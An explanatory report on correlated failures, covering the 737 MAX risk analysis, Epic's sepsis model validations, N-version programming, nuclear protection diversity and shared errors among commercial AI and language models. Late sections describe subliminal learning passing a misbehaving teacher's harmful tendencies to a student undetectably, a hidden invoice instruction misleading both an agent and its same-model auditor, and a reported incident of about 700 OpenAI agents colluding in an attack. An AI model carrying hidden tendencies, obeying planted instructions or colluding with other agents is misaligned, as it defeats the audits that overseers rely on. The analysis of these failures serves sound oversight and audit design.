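A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years makes 216,000 aircraft-years, so 15 accidents would be one per 14,400 aircraft-years. At 1,500 flights a year per aircraft, the chance of a fatal accident would be about one in 22 million per flight. An airline with 50 of these aircraft would expect one accident every 288 years, so its own safety record would almost certainly show nothing wrong.

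One accident is very little evidence for such a calculation. An estimate of 15 scaled up from a single crash alone would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 84. A regulator can narrow this range by separately estimating how often the fault is triggered and how often pilots recover, but the result depends on those assumptions.

The FAA completed its analysis in December 2018 and let the aircraft keep flying. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended this decision by saying that the agency had issued an emergency directive within days of the first crash. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months after the first, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA's forecast of fifteen crashes in 45 years averages one every three years, or about a 13% chance of a crash in any five months. The forecast for those five months should have been lower still, because the FAA had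 certified the 737 MAX only in 2017 and most of the 4,800 aircraft were not yet flying. The second crash suggests that the analysis underestimated the risk. A later National Academies review found that staff who used the FAA's method lacked training and expertise, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

NHTSA could make a similar projection for school buses by multiplying the number of illegal passes by the chance that a child is in the road and the chance that the car then hits the child. At 1.5 citations a week, an unrepaired fault would produce about 54 citations in a 36-week school year. In one of Austin's 19 incidents, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. If that proportion is typical, cars would pass about three buses a year with a child in the road. But one case in 19 is consistent with a true proportion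 anywhere from 0.1% to 26%.

Waymo's defence concerns the last part of the calculation. It told NHTSA that its pedestrian-detection sensors kept working while cars passed the buses, and no car hit anybody. The Austin district still asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

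Waymo's position has some merit, because keeping its cars off the road would shift some trips to human drivers, and Waymo claims that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. But it could have avoided most of that shift by keeping its cars off only the streets with school bus stops, when buses stop there, until it had shown that the repair worked. It imposed similar restrictions the following spring because of flooding.

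## The Epic sepsis model: one product in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their own hospital.

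### What the score means

The first version was a logistic regression. It multiplied facts from a patient's record, including any antibiotic orders, by fixed weights and added the results to get a total, z. A logistic regression converts z to a predicted probability of 100 / (1 + e^(−z)) percent. Epic's model produced a score from 0 to 100 and recalculated it several times an hour. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Karandeep Singh, who worked on several of the Michigan studies, described the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

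Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every hospital used the same model weights but chose its own score for triggering an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan used 6.

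### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The researchers measured the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

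At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and treated the time a clinician intervened as the time of onset. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Singh described Epic's analysis as less useful to hospitals and patients, but did not call it wrong. Because the fault was in the specification, a model that predicted the same target more accurately would still have had it.

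According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. An earlier warning could have helped them, but there was only one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

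### Scores that followed the doctor

Using antibiotic orders as an input created another problem. If an order added 1 to z, a patient's score of 4 would rise to about 10, well above Michigan's threshold, but only because a doctor had already begun treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input reveals part of the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

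| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases detected at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Signs of treatment included orders for blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics and fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When the model's predictions could have given a doctor new information, they were no better than guessing. An auditor who tested the model on complete records would have measured 0.87 and probably approved it.

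Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows with good results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Epic cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. These figures are compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert that brings a nurse to the bedside may speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In that case, the improvement would be partly due to the hospital's workflow.

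### One formula, different patients

Because the weights were fixed, differences in performance had to come from the patients, their records and the habits of the staff. For example, the model receives an early clue if doctors order cultures at the first suspicion of infection, but the same patient's score may stay low for hours at a hospital where doctors wait for laboratory results. Anthropic's copies of Claude, by contrast, differed because of the servers that ran them.

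*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, which probably occur together.

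Departments within one hospital can also differ. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared the clinical measurements of patients with and without sepsis in nine departments. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the measurements differed significantly between the two groups, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate differed significantly in all nine departments. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast between departments.

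A change in patients can also affect many hospitals at once. When COVID-19 arrived, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported the increase. Part of the rise was reasonable because the remaining patients were sicker, but Piatek reports that the model may also have become less accurate.

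Independent studies of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget reported that researchers at Northwell Health calculated a mean of 0.65. Differences between hospitals don't explain all of this range, because Kamran and colleagues obtained both 0.47 and 0.87 at a single hospital by changing which scores they counted.

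### A second version with local training

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained its copy on about 250,000 patient encounters, using the architecture, inputs and training settings that Epic had chosen (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Copies of the second version therefore share a design but not the same parameters, so a design fault affects every hospital, but a fault in one hospital's training data affects only that hospital.

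In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested locally trained copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which each copy detected 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
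|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that detects 60% of counted cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of these cases.

A limit in the shared design makes the model's scores unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored first-hour scores when the count was missing. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the model detected about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. How often the count is missing in the first hour depends partly on how quickly a hospital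 can draw and test blood.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in 2024. They recorded scores for 198,494 encounters but did not show them to staff, so they could not influence treatment. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, 0.94 under a definition based on hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

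The mix of patients also affected the result. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A hospital with many minor emergency visits can therefore report a high overall AUROC even if the model ranks admitted patients much less accurately.

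Label leakage may also remain. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues (2026) report. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, three years after the second came out. Each health system decides when to replace its sepsis model, whereas Waymo updated its own fleet.

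### Five thousand patients from five hospitals

An auditor who wants to know how well the model works nationally needs many hospitals as well as many patients. Patients at one hospital share its laboratory, its staff and its typical illnesses, so each additional patient there adds less new information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of patients per hospital and r is the correlation within hospitals, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

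Suppose that the model misses 40% of sepsis cases on average and that r is 0.02. Even with r this small, the miss rates of individual hospitals have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. The auditor can review up to 5,000 patients with sepsis.

| Hospitals | Patients from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients | 95% margin of error for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
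| 1 | 5,000 | 101 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 21 | 238 | ±6 points |
| 50 | 100 | 3.0 | 1,680 | ±2.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1.2 | 4,240 | ±1.5 points |

The margins for one and five hospitals are too optimistic, because so few hospitals are not enough to estimate how much hospitals vary. The same correction applies when a test finds no failures. If 5,000 results from five hospitals included no failures, the 3/n bound would give an upper limit of roughly 3/238, or 1.3%, instead of 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

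However many patients one hospital contributes, they provide no more evidence about the average hospital than 1/r independent patients would, or 50 in this example. The 38,455 stays in the 2021 study were therefore strong evidence about Michigan but much weaker evidence about the average US hospital. The published confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.62 to 0.64, applies only to Michigan.

The formula also assumes that the auditor chooses hospitals at random, but the published validations come mainly from large academic health systems with their own researchers. Patients there tend to be sicker, which may make the model look worse than it would at a small community hospital. However, a small hospital with a slow laboratory might have problems that an academic centre doesn't have.

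A good national average does not help a hospital where the model works badly. To estimate its own miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 100 sepsis cases. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals, recorded 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need nearly a year to record enough cases.

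### Why staff rarely report a missed case

Nurses can see the model's false alarms, but its misses are harder to notice because patients get sicker in hospitals every day and the screen shows nothing unusual. In the Michigan study, the model missed an average of about five cases a day. Yet the first independent validation appeared three years after Epic released the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

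Staff complaints therefore tend to lead hospitals to raise the alert threshold or turn the alerts off, as STAT reports some hospitals did. Missed cases then increase, but they give nobody a new reason to complain.

Medical records can hide missed cases too. The criteria in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient was counted as not having it, and the low score looked correct. Reviewing the charts of some patients who died or deteriorated after low scores would help find these cases.

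Pooling results across hospitals reveals a change much sooner. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from 40% to 50% at every hospital. Detecting the change takes about 385 sepsis cases from before the update and 385 from after it, by the sample-size formula used above for Anthropic's server pools. A hospital with 10 cases a month would need more than three years to collect the second group. A hundred such hospitals together would need 12 days. Comparing each hospital with its own past would remove most of the effect of differences between hospitals.

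Hospitals would not need to share patients' records. Wong and colleagues analysed the data separately at each of their four sites and combined only the results. Hospitals could do the same every month if they agreed on one definition of sepsis and one rule for which scores to count.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall and a device as one event. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

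Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), which does not require prospective tests on patients. In one study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 903 devices, also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so they are not fully independent evidence.

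About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that testing before release misses faults that soon appear in use. But many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which also raises the share of early recalls. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

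The recall rate is a poor estimate of how many devices have faults, because manufacturers recall a device only after somebody notices the problem. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so their count would omit a faulty model that a company repaired in an ordinary update.

### What the FDA covers

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that companies often evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as patients, records and clinical practice change. The agency asks which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, what should trigger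 closer investigation, and how they combine automated monitoring with expert review.

These are the right questions for a fault like the one in Epic's first model, but the request only sought discussion and proposed no new rules. Earlier in 2025, the FDA had issued draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide for AI-enabled devices, according to Healthcare Brew. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused, but somebody must first suspect the product, and staff seldom do when a sepsis alert fails to appear.

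Much hospital software is outside this system. US law exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals as part of the company's records software, without FDA clearance. In 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis device, according to STAT. A recall study based on FDA records can include Bayesian Health's product but not a sepsis score that the agency never reviewed.

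Epic rejected the criticism that its model was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Seeing the formula helps an auditor, but a nurse who sees a score of 5 is unlikely to be able to tell whether it should be 7. Tests of the second version suggest that hospitals can validate more complex models, although an editorial published with the 2021 study warned that they might be unable to. An auditor needs only the scores and the patients' outcomes, but many small hospitals have nobody to do the work.

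FDA clearance alone might not have exposed the fault in Epic's first model. A manufacturer could have submitted a test on past records that included scores from after treatment began. Such a test at Michigan gave an AUROC of 0.87. Regulators would have been much more likely to find the fault if they had required tests at several dissimilar hospitals, using only scores from before treatment, and regular publication of each hospital's results after release.

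## Separately built programs and models that fail on the same inputs

To catch sepsis cases that Epic's model misses, a hospital could buy a second model from another company and respond to an alert from either one. This helps only if the second model catches some of the patients the first one misses. Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1970s through N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to one specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voting mechanism accepts the majority's output.

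*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of separately written programs. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

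The technique is most valuable if the programs fail independently, because they then very rarely fail together. Many engineers assumed this independence, and some proposed testing each program less because the vote would catch its mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. The system had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

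The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If they had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

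The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. One of these shared faults arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, so a clearer specification would probably not have prevented it.

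Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on about four inputs in 100,000, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, the development process was casual and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They claimed that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

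Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure joint failures. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined how this happens. The UCLA group had not tested for independence or published failure rates. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

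The best evidence in the reply comes from a larger study led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 test inputs. Its development method was close to the one the critics preferred, and one of those critics, John Kelly, took part. The study also found that failures were not independent. Groups of three programs failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

These results settle the dispute over whether the tested programs failed independently, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a big commercial system. Knight and Leveson noted the same limitation in 1986.

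The critics had a better argument about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. But when three programs give three different answers, the voter can detect that something is wrong. A railway can then turn the signal red, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working.

### Why difficult inputs defeat separate programs

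Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs can fail on the same inputs, even if their programmers never communicate and share no code, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. It measures how difficult x is across the population of programmers who might have written the program.

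For one fixed input, two separately chosen programs fail independently, so both fail with probability d(x)². The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of d(x)² over the inputs that occur in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = mean(d)² + variance(d).

Independent failures would give only the first term. Since a variance is never negative, the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

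Suppose d is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. On the difficult 1%, two programs both fail with probability 0.1², or 0.01, so they fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together once in a million. Because the first program fails only on difficult inputs, its failure raises the chance that the second also fails from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

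Voting can even increase the failure rate. If d is 0.6 on the difficult inputs, a single program fails on 60% of them, but a majority of three programs fails on 64.8%. Adding more programs brings the figure closer to 100%, because most of the programs usually fail on these inputs.

The formula gives an average over all pairs of programs that could have been written. It shows why an engineer should not assume that two programs fail independently. But a particular pair may do much better or worse than the average, so the engineer cannot use the formula to predict how often two existing programs will fail together.

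### Choosing different methods on purpose

Instead of simply keeping the teams apart, a manager can make them use different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, d_A or d_B, and

P(both fail) = mean(d_A) × mean(d_B) + covariance(d_A, d_B).

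The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of difficult inputs. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If a tenth of each method's difficult inputs are also difficult for the other, the programs fail together once in 100,000 inputs. That is a tenth of the rate from using one method twice, but still ten times the rate if the programs failed independently.

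Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar result for redundant hardware. These results are hard to apply because nobody knows the covariance in advance. Using two programming languages may prevent different coding slips, but it would not help if both programmers misunderstood the geometry. For systems in which two of three programs must agree, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that engineers could check in practice for choosing the best mix of methods.

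Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that diversity clearly brings some improvement, but that experts disagree about how much. The improvement is also hard to measure for any particular system. By the 3/n bound, an engineer needs 300,000 realistic tests without a joint failure to support a claim that two programs fail together less than once in 100,000 inputs.

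Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the technique again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, d(x) describes that model's weaknesses, and asking for ten versions does not change which inputs are difficult for it.

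### The beta factor

Engineers who design redundant equipment usually use a simpler calculation, based on the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup or checker. If each of two units fails with probability p, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is one in 1,000 and β is 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009, so the pair fails about once in 20,000 demands. Without shared causes, it would fail once in a million. The 5% of failures that the units share account for over 98% of the joint failures, so an engineer should work on those first.

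The expected β for diverse programmable electronics under the standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.5% to 5%, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist because joint failures are too rare for an estimate based on counts.

The beta-factor model and the difficulty function predict different effects from adding a third unit. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every unit, so a third unit cannot reduce the risk below βp. In the example from Eckhardt and Lee's theory, two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs and three fail together once in 100,000. Data on pairs alone cannot show which model is right.

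### Digital protection systems in nuclear reactors

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements such as pressure or temperature leave the safe range. It typically has several redundant channels, but if they all run the same software, one fault could disable them together.

Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with shared software faults mainly by requiring diversity. Its policy from that year told applicants to assume that such a fault could occur and to analyse its effect during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. This could be a lower-grade system or, if there was enough time, an operator acting by hand. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend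 on the protection system's computers.

In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy. Applicants can still follow the earlier approach, or use a risk assessment to justify other measures. If the risk is low enough, a plant may not need a diverse automatic backup. The policy still calls for independent displays and manual controls.

The change lets plants concentrate on the faults that matter most, instead of adding a second system with its own complexity and maintenance. But a risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely the channels are to fail together, which engineers find hard to measure. A modest target makes this easier. At Britain's Sizewell B reactor, the target for the software-based protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a later study found that one in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the British regulator accepted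 that figure. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 figure under the 3/n bound.

### Commercial AI systems that fail together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for joint failures in AI products already in use. For each of three tasks, they compared three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using 11 test datasets across the tasks. On every dataset, all three systems were wrong on the same inputs more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

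| Task and test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging the tone of reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Recognising spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

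On the first two sets, joint failures were four to five times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. On the last set, where the systems were most accurate, joint failures were about 260 times as common. A customer who multiplied the three error rates for that set would have expected all three systems to fail together on about one command in 26,000, but they did so on one in 100.

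Updates did little to fix these shared failures. Toups and colleagues followed the systems from 2020 to 2022 and examined each case in which one of them improved. Both competitors had also failed on 27% of the inputs that the system originally got wrong, but on only 10% of those it later got right. When Amazon's analysis of reviews improved on one test set, none of the 303 reviews it corrected were ones that both competitors had got wrong.

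Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that a high rate of joint failure does not prove that the systems share data or code, because some inputs may be harder than others. Toups and colleagues did not correct for this because, they argued, difficulty depends on who is judging. They easily labelled the faces in their examples that all three systems had failed on, so a human reviewer could have caught some failures that a third AI system missed. But people also share weaknesses. On a set of skin images, dermatologists tended to be right or wrong together even more than the AI models did.

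### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

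On the first leaderboard, the average pair agreed on 42.3% of these questions, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60%, compared with 33% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Whether two models came from the same company made a fairly small difference. After allowing for accuracy and the other recorded characteristics, models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors on the first leaderboard and 2.2 points more on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the fitted formula predicts 13.5 points more agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than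 average. A customer who buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less protection than they might expect.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. In a good multiple-choice question, some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing implies. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case the study would count two models that both answered correctly as sharing an error. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often a second model would catch the first one's mistakes.

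Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions wrongly and its judge 20%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, so it accepts the 65% on which both are right and another 9% on which both make the same mistake. The model's measured accuracy is 74%, but its true accuracy is 70%. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

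In another test, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. But applying to more firms helped them much less than it would have if the firms had decided independently.

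### How models pass on their faults

Models from different companies may learn the same mistake from the same web pages. Many products also start from the same base model, which each company then trains further for its own purpose. A fault in the base model can survive in all of them despite their different names and final weights, so a buyer who compares only the companies' names will not discover it.

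Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Deleting passages that contain obvious errors may not stop the first model's faults from passing to the new one. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The same method also passed on harmful tendencies from a teacher trained to misbehave.

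The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The study's mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any material moves the student's weights slightly in the direction the teacher's moved. The numbers contain no hidden message that a person or a different model could read, so an auditor who searches the training data for suspicious content will find nothing. The auditor would have to find out which model wrote the data and whether it shares a base model with the student.

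Copies of a model can also influence one another while they run. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack. The agents exchanged messages as well as sharing weights.

### AI auditors built on the model they audit

Shared faults matter especially when one AI system audits another. For example, an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice might mislead both the agent processing the invoice and an auditor built on the same model. Giving the auditor access to the agent's internals would not help if the auditor misread the evidence.

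Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits on three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. They assess the second with a beta factor, the fraction of misses that come from shared causes. If the audited model and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and the beta factor is 90%, slightly more than 9% of faults escape both. The auditor then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the model misses. If the company's internal audit team reports 60% of what the auditor finds, the audit reveals 5.9% of the faults that the model misses.

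The 5.9% follows entirely from the assumptions and is not a measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their calculations are not evidence about any deployed agent.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| β for an auditor from the same model family | 0.90 | Assumed |
| β for a different version of the model with some shared tools | 0.70 | Assumed |
| β for a different model family and vendor | 0.46 | Calculated from another study's measurement of AI judges |
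| β for models from several vendors plus a fixed rule-based check | 0.05 | Top of the range quoted from IEC 61508 |
| Chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found | 0.6 | Assumed |

When they varied the first and last values within a range they considered plausible, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

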